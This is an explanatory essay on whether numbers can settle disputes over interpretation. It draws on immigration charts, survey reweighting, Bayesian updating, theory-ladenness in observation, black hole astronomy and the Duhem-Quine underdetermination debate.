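# Can numbers settle questions of interpretation? Data, assumptions and disputes over what a chart shows

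## What people disagree about when they disagree about a chart

Interpreting data means drawing a claim about the world from recorded numbers, and people who accept the same numbers often draw different claims. Philosophers of science, statisticians and psychologists have studied these disputes to explain them and to find out whether more or better numbers can end them. Two charts of the US population are a good first example, because people can disagree about what they show while accepting every figure.

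Hans-Jörg Schulz posted two charts on Twitter. The first plots the share of US residents who are immigrants, on an axis from 0 to 16%. The curve falls from the 1920s until around 1970, then rises steeply. The second plots the share who are not immigrants, on an axis from 0 to 100%, and looks nearly flat. Fung (2026) pointed out in *Mirror images* that both charts come from the same dataset, which counts each person as either an immigrant or a non-immigrant.

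The Pew Research Center's table *Immigrant Share of Population* puts immigrants at 14.6% of the US population in 1910, 4.7% in 1970 and 12.9% in 2012. Its later *What the data says about immigrants in the U.S.* puts the share at a record 15.8% in January 2025. From 1970 to 2025, the immigrant share more than tripled, rising by 11.1 percentage points, while the non-immigrant share fell by about 12%, from 95.3% to 84.2%. The change fills roughly 70% of the height of a chart of the immigrant share that runs from zero to 16%, and 11% of the height of a chart of the non-immigrant share that runs from zero to 100%.

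The charts differ in both the group they show and the range of the axis. Fung separated these differences by turning the first chart upside down and relabelling it, so that it plots non-immigrants over the 16 points just below 100%. The steep rise becomes a steep fall. The choice of group affects what readers notice, but the second chart looks flat because of its axis. Fung adds that the designer may only have followed a sensible guideline that an area chart should start at zero. Both charts start at zero, so the guideline does not help anyone choose between them.

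Both sides therefore accept everything in the table. They disagree about whether eleven points in 55 years is a lot, which depends on a comparison that someone has to choose. Someone planning English classes has reason to compare the immigrant share with its own past, while someone asking whether immigrants are anywhere near a majority has reason to use the full scale. In *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it "scope dilution" when an unwelcome trend is set against a baseline so broad that the trend seems to vanish, as when a writer presents COVID-19 deaths as a small fraction of the whole population. The 0 to 100% chart has that form, but it is less clear that it misleads. On their account, a scale misleads when it distorts the relationship that viewers are supposed to assess, and somebody must already have decided which relationship that is.

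Besides calling a trend a "surge" or "stasis", one can look at its rate of growth, as Bier (2026) did in *US Immigrant Share Growing at the Slowest Pace Since the 1960s*. A share can be near its record and also be growing unusually slowly.

### Data, phenomena and readings

Data are the recorded results of observation or measurement, before anyone draws conclusions from them. They become evidence when someone uses them for or against a claim. Using them this way requires background assumptions, which are the beliefs, often unstated, that a person needs to get from the data to the conclusion. A reading is a claim about what a dataset or chart shows, together with the assumptions that connect the data to that claim.

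The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer. A reading is evidence about a patient's temperature only if thermometers of this kind, used in this way, track temperature well enough. The inference depends on this assumption even if the person taking the reading never considered it. Philosophers call this dependence on theoretical assumptions theory-ladenness.

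In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) drew a further distinction, between data and phenomena. A phenomenon is a stable fact or regularity in the world that people use data to detect. Their main example is the melting point of lead. Nobody sees that lead melts at 327 °C, though an earlier philosopher, Ernest Nagel, had treated that statement as a report of something seen. In a standard method, an experimenter puts powdered lead in a thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside and records the temperature when the tube changes colour. The sensor and the lead are never at quite the same temperature, and no observer can be sure of catching the first instant of melting. The data are the slightly different readings from repeated trials.

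To get from the scatter to the melting point, the experimenter takes an average. Write each measurement as

x = μ + e,

where μ is the true melting point and e is the combined effect of all the small disturbances in that trial. If the disturbances act independently, have roughly equal size, push up as often as down and add together, the measurements form an approximate bell curve around μ, and their mean is a good estimate of it. The uncertainty of that mean (its standard error) is the spread of the measurements divided by the square root of their number, so it shrinks as the trials pile up. The published result, say 327.5 ± 0.1 °C, need not match any number in the notebook.

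All this assumes that no systematic error remains. More data reduce the scatter but do not correct a false assumption that applies to every measurement. If the sensor always reads half a degree too low, the average will approach a value that is too low by the same amount, and a thousand more trials will only make that wrong value look more precise.

Bogen and Woodward argue that phenomena are stable because a manageably small number of causes produce them. Lead, for example, melts through a characteristic change in its crystal structure wherever the temperature and pressure are right. Each item of data, by contrast, depends on the sample, the instrument, the observer's eyesight and many other conditions peculiar to one laboratory. Different procedures should therefore detect the same real phenomenon. In 1973 physicists detected weak neutral currents, a form of interaction between particles,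 in about 100 of some 290,000 photographs taken at CERN. A second group found them in a different kind of data, records from electronic detectors in the United States. When an effect appears only in one very specialised set of data, scientists have grounds to suspect an artefact.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sabina Leonelli objects to the distinction on the grounds that data are less bound to one setting than Bogen and Woodward claimed, since suitably packaged data can be passed to new users and stay useful. The immigration figures clearly are passed on in this way. Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, restated the distinction and replied to several objections. The part of it that is useful for disputes about charts is modest and hard to deny. The curve is an estimate of the number of immigrants who actually live in the country, based on the answers that households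 gave to census and survey takers.

### Five places where readings part

Between a dataset and a conclusion there are at least five places where two people can separate.

- What the numbers measure: in the Pew Research Center table, the immigrant share in 2012 is close to that of 1910 (12.9% against 14.6%), but with immigrants' children included it is far lower (24.5% against 34.7%).
- How someone processed them: Robert Millikan, measuring the charge of the electron in 1912, wrote "Publish" beside the data for one oil drop, then left it out after it yielded an aberrant value.
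- Which pattern is real: in the 1920s Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from bombarded elements at nearly the same rate when a visitor, James Chadwick, had secretly made sure that no particles could reach the screen.
- What caused it: some charts collected by Fu and colleagues set rising carbon dioxide beside rising crop yields, with no mention of irrigation or fertiliser.
- How much it matters: Trump administration officials call an apparent fall in the US population a "major win", while most economists and demographers warn of severe consequences, according to Mann (2026), in *Economists say U.S. population loss threatens prosperity*.

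Fu and colleagues divide the subject into six parts: data, analysis, visual encoding, text, reasoning and the audience's interpretation. Among the 700 data narratives they annotated, the most common problem was a wrong or misattributed number (20.2%), followed by text that did not match its chart (16.6%) and selective reasoning (14.5%). They drew heavily on claims that fact-checkers had rated false or partly true and on websites that contest scientific consensus, so these are not error rates for charts in general. Their scheme is also designed to find faults, whereas people can disagree at any of the five points listed earlier without either of them having made a mistake.

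People can accept the figures in a chart but disagree about whether they show a real change. In the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of about 60,000 households, the estimated number of immigrants fell from 53.3 million in January 2025 to 51.9 million in June. This could mean that more than a million people left, but a fall like this can also reflect non-response, gaps in the survey's coverage or the population totals to which statisticians scale the answers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Population Estimates Show Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Camarota and Zeigler (2025), in *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey*, put the fall at 2.2 million by August and argued that it was very likely real, though they acknowledged that immigrants might have become more reluctant to answer.

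The St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025) examines how survey responses become population estimates. Each respondent represents some number of residents, and the survey's statisticians set these weights to match fixed totals for age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, but not birthplace. When immigrants drop out of the survey, other respondents have to represent more residents to make up the total. Between January and November 2025, the number of native-born respondents fell by 6.2%, yet the estimated native-born population aged 16 and over rose by 3.8 million. The Congressional Budget Office had projected growth of about 1 million.

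To find out whether the immigrants had left or had merely stopped answering, the economists turned to employers' payrolls:

1. Payrolls grew by 499,000 jobs, or about 512,000 in the household survey's terms.
2. If the native-born population grew by 1 million and 59% of them worked, they would have filled 590,000 jobs, which is 78,000 more than the economy added.
3. Immigrant employment must then have fallen by 78,000. With 63.5% of immigrants in work, that means about 123,000 fewer immigrants.

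The central bank's lower estimate of job growth gives an answer of 627,000, while the survey's figure for the same group and months was 1.86 million.

The smaller estimate is fragile, because if the native-born population grew by 800,000 instead of 1 million, the same calculation gives a slight rise in the number of immigrants. The claim that the survey overstated the fall is much stronger, because getting back to 1.86 million would take native-born growth of at least 2.3 million, more than double the projection. The two camps also moved closer. After the government reweighted the survey, Camarota (2026) wrote in *Immigrant Population Down, but Maybe Less than We Thought* that the decline since January 2025 was real but smaller than the 2025 data had indicated. The exchange did not address whether a smaller immigrant population is good news.

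### Credence and Bayes' rule

A little probability makes it possible to say how far a piece of evidence ought to move someone. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A credence of 20% in a hypothesis corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, joins them:

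odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

For simplicity, we can assume that either most of the immigrants missing from the survey are still in the country or most have left. We would expect roughly the observed fall in the survey count under either hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Even a large fall shouldn't change anyone's mind about which hypothesis is true.

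Suppose payroll figures like these have an 80% chance of appearing if most of the immigrants stayed and a 20% chance if most left (the numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. Before seeing the figures, Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that most stayed, and Ben thinks there is an 80% chance.

| | Credence before | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
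| Ana | 20% | 1 to 4 | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Ben | 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Both move in the same direction, but they still disagree because they started with different estimates. A second, independent piece of evidence with the same ratio would bring Ana to 80% and Ben to about 98%. As long as they agree about the ratios, enough evidence of this kind will bring their estimates close together.

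Ana and Ben can accept the same payroll data and still disagree about the ratios, however, because the 80% and the 20% depend on assumptions about who appears on payrolls. Someone who thinks that most of the departed immigrants had worked off the books would expect steady payrolls in either case, so that person's ratio would drop towards 1. Bayes' rule also doesn't measure how much a conclusion matters, so Ana and Ben could end with identical credences and still want opposite policies.

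### Three answers to the question

Accurate numbers can settle some disputes about a chart, such as when someone has misquoted a statistic and the right one can be looked up. In other disputes, accurate figures and a well-designed chart may not be enough. In *Viral Visualizations*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed almost half a million tweets about charts of the coronavirus pandemic and followed five Facebook groups through its first six months. People who opposed mask rules often used the same datasets as health officials. They examined sources, debated chart design with some skill, and concluded that the crisis was over. The paper calls it naive realism to treat public health data as simply objective truth. The groups were organised around opposition, so they are a poor guide to how an undecided reader behaves, but they do suggest that missing data and bad charts don't explain every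 such dispute.

Lee and colleagues' second answer is that numbers never settle questions of interpretation, because "there is no such thing as dispassionate or objective data analysis". The philosopher Helen Longino likewise holds that researchers' values and theories shape the selection of data from the start. *Same facts, different interpretations* (Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues, 2007) reports repeated surveys of the same Americans during the Iraq war, with results that fit this view. Most respondents held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts, but their interpretations differed by party, and their opinions of how the government was handling the war followed those interpretations. Philosophers also raise a more general worry, called underdetermination, that the available evidence may fail to decide between rival beliefs. But the fact that every analysis has assumptions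 does not by itself show that no analysis can settle anything. Pettersson's laboratory had its assumptions too, and Chadwick's trick with the screen still discredited its data.

According to the third answer, numbers can settle a dispute once the people involved have stated and tested their assumptions. Chadwick tested the assumption that the assistants saw flashes only when there were flashes to see. The payroll calculation tested the assumption that someone missing from the survey no longer lives in the country. But every test depends on assumptions of its own, and someone has to decide when to stop asking for more tests. The payroll calculation, for example, relied on a projected million native-born residents. It is also unclear what there would be to test when two people agree on how many immigrants have left and why, but only one of them is pleased about it.

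## How assumptions enter the data: theory-ladenness

If every test depends on assumptions, then two people in a dispute may have built their beliefs into their data before they compare it. The philosopher of science Norwood Hanson raised this worry in the 1950s when he argued that seeing is itself theory-laden. "Theory-ladenness" now refers to four different claims. Theory may affect what people see, what they attend to, what their words mean, and what they take an instrument's output to measure. Someone can accept one claim and reject another, and some threaten the use of data much more than others.

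### Seeing

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students playing cards, including trick cards with the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black four of hearts. Each card appeared for 10 milliseconds at first, then for longer periods of up to a second, until the student had named it correctly twice running. Students needed 28 milliseconds on average for a normal card and 114 for a trick card. All but one mistook a trick card for a normal one at least once. Some saw a compromise, such as a purple six of hearts when the card was a red six of spades.

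The historian of science Thomas Kuhn concluded that things look different to people with different concepts. He applied this to the eighteenth-century chemists Joseph Priestley, who thought that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier, who thought that it uses up oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Kuhn's view, the two men should have had different visual experiences while watching the same experiment.

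The cards give weak support to so strong a claim. Students recognised about 90% of the trick cards within one second. They needed 360 milliseconds on average to recognise their first trick card, but only 84 once they had seen two or three. Expectation slowed their recognition, but a little experience removed most of the delay. FORRT's replication record for *On the Perception of Incongruity* lists one replication, which Horner and Tung did in 2011. Its outcome was mixed, and its findings did not fit the idea that people resist incongruity.

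In the 1980s the argument moved to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line that ends in arrowheads looks shorter than an equal line whose end-strokes splay outwards. One line still looks longer to people who have measured both and know they are equal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that the visual system works largely without access to a person's beliefs. If so, Fodor argued in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), two creatures with the same perceptual psychology will generally observe the same things, however much their theories differ. This matters for disputes because an argument needs premises that both sides accept, and the more two people disagree about, the fewer they share. They can look at something together without agreeing on any premises first.

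Churchland (1988) replied that Fodor's account of vision was almost certainly false, and that even if it were true, it would not give knowledge a theory-neutral foundation. The illusion helps support the second point, since a visual mistake doesn't become neutral when everyone makes it and no argument can correct it. Fodor (1988) answered that people may still have enough neutral observation to discover their perceptual biases and correct for them, roughly as someone does by measuring the two lines with a ruler.

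Part of this dispute comes from confusing perceptual experience with perceptual judgement, which Ishida and Tsugita separate in *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*. After you measure the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler, they still look unequal, but you judge them to be equal. The illusion supports Fodor about the experience, while much of Churchland's case concerns the judgement. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Muller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation*, consider whether the visual system might be open to influence over a long period. Even if it is, adopting a new theory won't immediately make the lines look equal.

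Brewer and Lambert, in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, take a middle position that fits the evidence better than either extreme. They agree with Fodor about the illusion, but they also collect cases in which belief does seem to affect perception, all involving things that were faint, ambiguous or hard to judge. In one experiment, students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall, and those who expected the heavier ball to fall faster were more likely to report that it did. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which observers detected by judging slight changes in a spark. About a hundred scientists published some 300 papers on N-rays before an American physicist, Robert Wood, disturbed the apparatus during a visit and found that Blondlot's observers still reported seeing the rays.

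When the stimulus is strong, people can see what their theories rule out. Tycho Brahe saw a new star in 1572 although Aristotelian theory ruled one out. A line plotted on a chart is also a strong stimulus. Prior belief may affect which part of the line stands out, but two people who argue about the immigration curve are very unlikely to see different curves.

### Attention and words

Kuhn also claimed that theory directs attention, and this is easier to accept. He imagined Galileo and an Aristotelian physicist watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian sees the swinging stone as an object held back from falling straight down, so he records its weight, how high someone raised it and how long it takes to come to rest. Galileo sees it as moving along part of a circle, so he records the length of the pendulum, the angle and the time per swing. Neither makes a mistake, but the Aristotelian's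 records leave out the time per swing, so nobody could look it up there later.

The harm done by an observer's assumptions depends on whether the record contains more than the observer was looking for. In 1978 the astronomer James Christy noticed a fuzzy patch on some photographs of Pluto. He went back to older pictures, many of which he had already studied closely to calculate Pluto's orbit, and found that the patch was there too and moved in a regular way. It was Pluto's moon Charon, and he used the old photographs to work out its orbit. Drawings give less chance to correct such an oversight, because they include only what the observer chose to draw. Arthur Worthington, who studied splashing drops in the 1870s, drew the splashes as symmetrical. When he turned to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find that they were irregular. He had drawn a few irregular splashes earlier but dismissed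 them as accidents.

According to the claim that words are theory-laden, people with different theories can use the same term and mean different things. One physicist writes "temperature" and thinks of a fluid called caloric, while another thinks of moving molecules. The strongest version holds that a word gets its meaning from the whole theory around it. Two people who disagree about anything would then mean different things by every word, and could not contradict each other. Fodor replied that some of a word's meaning may come from its causal connection to things in the world. People call snow white because they learned to use the word around white things, whatever they believe about light.

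Researchers often avoid this problem by using a description that assumes less. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has measles, they can report measles symptoms, or just red spots. Many disagreements about a record are also not about wording, as when two anatomists argue over whether a stain caused a dark spot in a microscope image.

### What an instrument's output measures

Theory is hardest to remove from the step between an instrument's output and the thing it is supposed to measure. A coloured brain scan is a good example, because it looks like a photograph of thinking. The scanner picks up radio signals from protons in the blood. These signals fade at a different rate where the blood carries more oxygen, so software can use them to estimate oxygen levels across the brain. Researchers then assume that blood just downstream of active nerve cells carries more oxygen, and use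 this to estimate activity and colour the picture. Someone who accepted the radio signals but rejected the last assumption could map blood oxygen but not brain activity.

The immigration curve likewise depends on the weights that statisticians give to survey answers, and neither good eyesight nor careful wording removes that dependence.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can turn all this into a short argument:

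1. All data depend on theory.
2. People on opposite sides of a dispute hold different theories.
3. So they have no data in common.
4. So data cannot settle which of them is right.

The first premise is true if it means that all data depend on some theory. The second is true if it means that the two sides differ about at least one theory. But the third line follows only if the data depend on the theory in dispute, and often they don't. For example, two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can both trust the thermometer.

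Priestley and Lavoisier had plenty of data in common despite their different theories, contrary to what Kuhn's analogy with the cards would lead one to expect. Priestley taught Lavoisier a test for an unknown gas. The experimenter runs a sample into a measuring tube that stands upside down over water, notes the water level, adds what Priestley called nitrous air (now nitric oxide), and notes the level again. Priestley took the change as a measure of how much phlogiston the gas contained. Lavoisier came to take it as a measure of free oxygen, but he went on reporting the same water levels as Priestley after he had given up phlogiston. Their figures for how long mice lived and candles burned in closed jars were also similar.

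Shared data is not enough to settle a dispute, though. Both men could explain the water levels, and the physicist Pierre Duhem later gave general reasons why rival theories can often explain the same result. To make progress, the two sides need a result that only one of them would expect.

Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon and some other elements, which suggested that the atoms were breaking up, but Ernest Rutherford's laboratory had seen no such flashes in similar experiments. James Chadwick could have watched the screen himself, but a different count would not have shown who was right. Instead, he secretly blocked the particles' path at intervals while the assistants counted. If they were seeing particles, their counts should have dropped sharply when the path was blocked. The counts hardly dropped, which suggested that expectation was producing the flashes.

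Pettersson could accept this test without agreeing with Rutherford about silicon, because he only had to agree that a particle that never reaches the screen can't make it flash. Both sides accepted the result and rejected the data, so the sceptic's conclusion is false as a general claim. But the test showed only that the assistants' counts were worthless as evidence, not that silicon never breaks up.

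### When an assumption does harm

The argument is much stronger when the data depend on the theory in dispute. Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, call this problem inferential circularity. It arises when someone uses a measurement as evidence for an assumption that was essential to producing it.

Their simplest example, from the physicist and historian Allan Franklin, is using a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when they get hotter. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when it gets hotter, so you have assumed part of what you set out to test. You can avoid this by calibrating the thermometer against one that works on another principle. Establishing the first reliable temperature scales was difficult, however.

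Doboszewski and Elder identify two conditions under which theory-ladenness becomes a problem. One is that an assumption makes a contrary result impossible, or very unlikely even if the assumption is false. The other is that nobody can independently check the step that relies on that assumption.

Particle physicists came close to the first of these while planning an experiment that later detected weak neutral currents. The original design recorded an event only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and neutral-current events produce no muon. Most physicists at the time believed that neutral currents did not exist, and the data would have seemed to support that belief whether or not it was true. The experimenters noticed the problem in time and changed the design.

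Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge also relied on an assumption about its subject, that charge comes in equal units. But, as Woodward pointed out, Millikan could still have got results that contradicted it. Suppose three oil drops carry charges of 3.2, 4.8 and 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. These are two, three and five times 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, as expected if that is the basic unit. A fourth drop with a charge of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs would mean that the unit is smaller or that there isn't one.

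The quality of a test like this depends on how the drops are selected. Brewer and Lambert cite the historian Gerald Holton, who found that Millikan omitted more than half of the observations in his notebooks from his published paper, although he stated there that he had included them all. An experimenter can have good reason to leave out a drop, such as a fault in the apparatus. But discarding values because they look wrong removes the results that could have counted against the assumption.

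### Five strategies from black hole astronomy

Black holes are a hard case because astronomers can learn very little about them without general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which is also the theory they want to test. In September 2015 the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded a gravitational wave, a ripple in space, from two colliding black holes. The wave changed the lengths of the detectors' arms by about 10⁻¹⁸ metres.

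To detect such a wave, physicists usually search the noisy data for patterns computed from general relativity. They then estimate the masses and spins of the black holes by working out which values would produce the signal. The detection does not depend on the theory in any worrying way, because a separate search that looked only for bursts of power at both detectors found the same signal, though with less confidence. If physicists calculate the masses and spins using general relativity and then use them to confirm the theory, however, their reasoning is circular.

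Doboszewski and Elder describe five strategies for dealing with problems like this.

*Independent evidence* is evidence about the same object from a method that does not rely on the disputed assumption. Researchers using the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes, estimated the mass of the black hole in the galaxy M87 by three methods, and all three gave about 6.5 billion times the mass of the sun. This agreement counts for less because all three methods relied on the same collection of simulations based on general relativity. Astronomers can also estimate the mass separately, from the motions of stars and gas in the galaxy.

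*Weakening* means varying the assumption, seeing how much the result changes, and widening the error bars to match. The Event Horizon Telescope team produced its image of M87 by several methods with different resolutions, then blurred the images to the most conservative of those resolutions. The drawback, which Ritson and Staley (2020) explain in *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism*, is that a measurement can separate two hypotheses only if the gap between their predictions is larger than the uncertainty. They discuss measurements from the ATLAS experiment at CERN. These relied on assumptions about how the parts of a proton share its momentum, and physicists then used the results to test such assumptions. One ratio, 1.295 with a total uncertainty of about 0.8%, could still count against some of the rival assumptions. Another, 10.31 with an uncertainty of about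 2%, could not be used to distinguish between them. The assumptions about protons contributed only a small part of the uncertainty, but the example shows how wide enough error bars stop anyone from claiming support that the data don't give.

With the *explicit* strategy, researchers calculate what a particular rival theory predicts and compare it with the data. The Event Horizon Telescope team did this for wormholes and for boson stars, which are hypothetical dense objects with no horizon. Researchers can test a rival this way only if someone has thought of it and worked out its consequences.

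The *generic effect* strategy partly avoids this limitation by looking for an effect that many rivals would share. If the objects that LIGO detects are not black holes but have some kind of surface, gravitational waves might bounce off it and arrive as echoes after the main signal. Researchers can look for echoes without knowing what the surface is made of. Searches have so far found none.

*Parameterisation* means adding adjustable quantities to the equations so that the data can favour a departure from the theory. In a much simplified form,

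predicted signal = signal from general relativity + δ × correction,

where δ is zero if general relativity is right. Physicists fit δ to the data and see whether it comes out at zero. This can reveal a departure that no existing theory predicts, but only if it has roughly the form of the correction, and the method still takes general relativity as its starting point.

No independent evidence is available for the masses and spins of two colliding black holes, since the collision happens once and only the gravitational wave reaches Earth. Weakening the claims doesn't help much either, because error bars wide enough to cover every alternative would leave little to report. Doboszewski and Elder think the other three strategies still justify optimism. That seems right up to a point, since each strategy could reveal a failure of general relativity. But a theory that no one has imagined, and that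 predicts nearly the same signals, could still go unnoticed.

### Undoing the processing

These strategies are little use to someone who does not know which assumptions went into a result. Boyd (2018), in *Evidence Enriched*, therefore argues that evidence should include a record of how researchers produced it. This means keeping the original data, the output of each processing step, and notes on how they collected the data and what each step did. Someone who rejects an assumption can then go back to the last stage that does not depend on it and redo the later steps under a different assumption.

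Boyd's example is the use of ancient Chinese records in modern astronomy. The observers wrote of "guest stars", "bushy stars" and "broom stars", and these categories don't match comets and supernovae (exploding stars). Broom stars had tails, so they were comets. The supernova of 1054 is recorded as a guest star, but so are more than 20 objects that moved across the sky, which supernovae don't do. Astronomers therefore have to check what the observers wrote about each object's movement and how long it stayed visible, rather than simply translate the terms. Historians did this for the supernova of 1054 and established that it remained visible until 6 April 1056. A date like that helps to test models of how supernovae fade.

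Researchers do not have to remove every assumption that conflicts with the theory they are testing. When Albert Michelson looked for the effect of the Earth's motion on light, he used a simplified account of optics that was strictly inconsistent with the theory under test. The expected effect was proportional to (v/c)², or about one part in 100 million, where v is the Earth's speed and c is the speed of light. Correcting the optics would have changed the prediction only by an amount proportional to (v/c)⁴, which is about 100 million times smaller and far too small for his instrument to detect. Boyd considers an incompatible assumption acceptable if replacing it would not change whether the theory fits the result.

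She also thinks that the fuller record removes apparent contradictions. Edwin Hubble put the expansion rate of the universe at about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec, whereas data from the Planck satellite gave 67.8. These figures conflict only when their assumptions are left out, because "500, given Hubble's assumptions" is consistent with "67.8, given Planck's". She is right, and this explains why old data need not be thrown away, but finding out how fast the universe is expanding still requires working out which assumptions are wrong.

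The record can show where to look. *Persistent Evidential Discordance* (Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros, 2024) applies Boyd's idea to experiments that keep giving opposite results. It recommends comparing the procedures step by step, since more data would not remove a systematic bias. In 1996, for instance, psychologists reported that people who had worked with words associated with old age walked more slowly afterwards. A second team tried to repeat the experiment with more participants, infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and experimenters who did not know its purpose. They did not find the effect, and suggested that it had appeared only when experimenters knew which group a participant was in. Chadwick found something similar in Pettersson's laboratory.

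Comparing results can also leave several possible explanations for a disagreement. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves from the vibrations of a large aluminium bar, but most other laboratories that tried could not confirm it. Their experiments differed from his in the sensors, the material of the bar, the electronics and the method of picking out a signal from noise. One of his errors was easy to identify from the records. He had found matching signals in two sets of data that he thought were simultaneous but were four hours apart. By 1975 many physicists had decided that he had not detected gravitational waves. Nobody conclusively disproved his findings, however, and the argument about whether the waves existed ended only with LIGO's detection in 2015.

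## Whether the same data can fit opposed theories

Priestley and Lavoisier could both explain the water levels in their tubes, so no one could choose between their theories from those levels alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this kind of underdetermination with a shopping trip. Someone spends exactly $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They cannot have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. If they bought at least one of each, four combinations fit.

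The word "underdetermination" covers two different problems. Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails and we can't tell which of the beliefs behind it was false. Contrastive underdetermination arises when several theories fit the same evidence, as with the four combinations of fruit. Either problem may be transient, meaning that more evidence would resolve it, or permanent, meaning that no possible evidence would. The fruit puzzle is transient because looking in the shopping bag would resolve it.

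### Duhem and the failed prediction

Pierre Duhem set out the holist problem in a book on physical theory in the early twentieth century. His argument runs as follows:

1. A hypothesis predicts nothing observable on its own. A physicist has to combine it with auxiliary assumptions, for example about how the instruments work.
2. If the prediction fails, at least one of the combined statements is false.
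3. The failure does not show which one.
4. So a failed prediction cannot, by itself, refute the hypothesis.

Duhem's example was a long dispute over whether light is a stream of fast particles or a wave in some medium. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the two speeds, and physicists took the result to show that light travels faster in air.

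According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Foucault saw a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. Inferring a speed from the spots requires assumptions about the apparatus. Inferring from that speed whether light consists of particles requires more assumptions, because the particle theory's prediction also relied on Newton's account of how water acts on the particles. Duhem thought that physicists could have changed that account and kept the particle theory if they had considered it worth the trouble.

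Duhem also thought that refuting the particle theory of light would not have proved the wave theory. If one of two contradictory theorems in geometry is false, the other must be true, but light might be something that neither side had thought of. He asked, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" This is the contrastive problem, and it would remain even if everyone knew exactly which assumption to blame for a failed prediction.

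Duhem expected the "good sense" of physicists to settle such matters eventually, and the history of two planets shows how far it can. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and this led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

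Mercury's orbit posed a similar problem. Its closest point to the Sun shifts over time in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. This time there was no such planet, and the fault was in Newton's theory. Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit.

Astronomers used good sense both times when they proposed an unseen planet, first to explain the orbit of Uranus and then that of Mercury, so good sense could not have shown them in advance that Neptune was real and Vulcan was not. But they could look for either planet without first deciding whether Newton was right. Blaming an auxiliary assumption is reasonable when its replacement leads to a new prediction that someone then tests. It becomes an evasion if people keep the replacement after the prediction fails.

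### Keeping a theory and being reasonable in keeping it

In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all beliefs. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. Suppose you believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but you go there and see none. You could give up the belief, or you could decide that you are on a different street, that you were wrong about what brick looks like, or that you are hallucinating. Quine concluded that a person can hold on to any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others, which could include the laws of logic.

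Quine did not think all these changes were sensible. He held that people prefer simple theories and alter as little of the web as they can. He later softened his view, holding that a test applies to a large enough cluster of beliefs rather than to the whole of science. The bolder version had more influence, and Laudan attacked that version in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990).

Laudan's objection depends on what Quine meant by "can". If Quine meant that people are psychologically able to keep any theory, he was right, but the point is obvious. If he meant that it is always reasonable to keep it, he needed an argument, and Laudan could not find one. Quine had shown at most that anyone can make a theory logically compatible with a result, which only requires dropping the assumptions that linked the theory to the failed prediction. But other results usually depend on those assumptions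 too. An astronomer could have protected Newton's theory from the evidence of Mercury's orbit by giving up the assumption that telescopes show where planets are, but would then have had to give up the discovery of Neptune and most of the evidence for Newton's theory.

Laudan also distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well. The stronger is that the evidence supports all rivals equally well, so that a flat Earth would be as well supported as a slightly flattened sphere. He thought the weaker claim might be true, but that only the stronger one would make scientific method useless.

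Laudan also used the shape of the Earth as his example of evidence that did decide between rival theories. In the early eighteenth century, Newton's followers expected the spinning Earth to bulge at the equator, while Descartes's followers expected a perfect sphere or one stretched towards the poles. The Academy of Sciences in Paris sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to measure it. The scientists who assembled the results generally favoured Descartes's side, yet they agreed with everyone else that the Earth is wider at the equator. Their surveying methods assumed neither theory. Laudan argues that anyone who accepted an ordinary rule, to prefer whichever rival predicts correctly in a test that presupposes neither, had to prefer Newton's theory to Descartes's. He does not say that the result proved Newton's mechanics.

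The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry offers a reply on Quine's behalf. The rules of good reasoning are themselves part of the web, so people could revise them too, and Laudan cannot simply take them for granted. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the rules are beyond question, but it matters much less when both sides of a dispute share them, as Newton's and Descartes's followers did.

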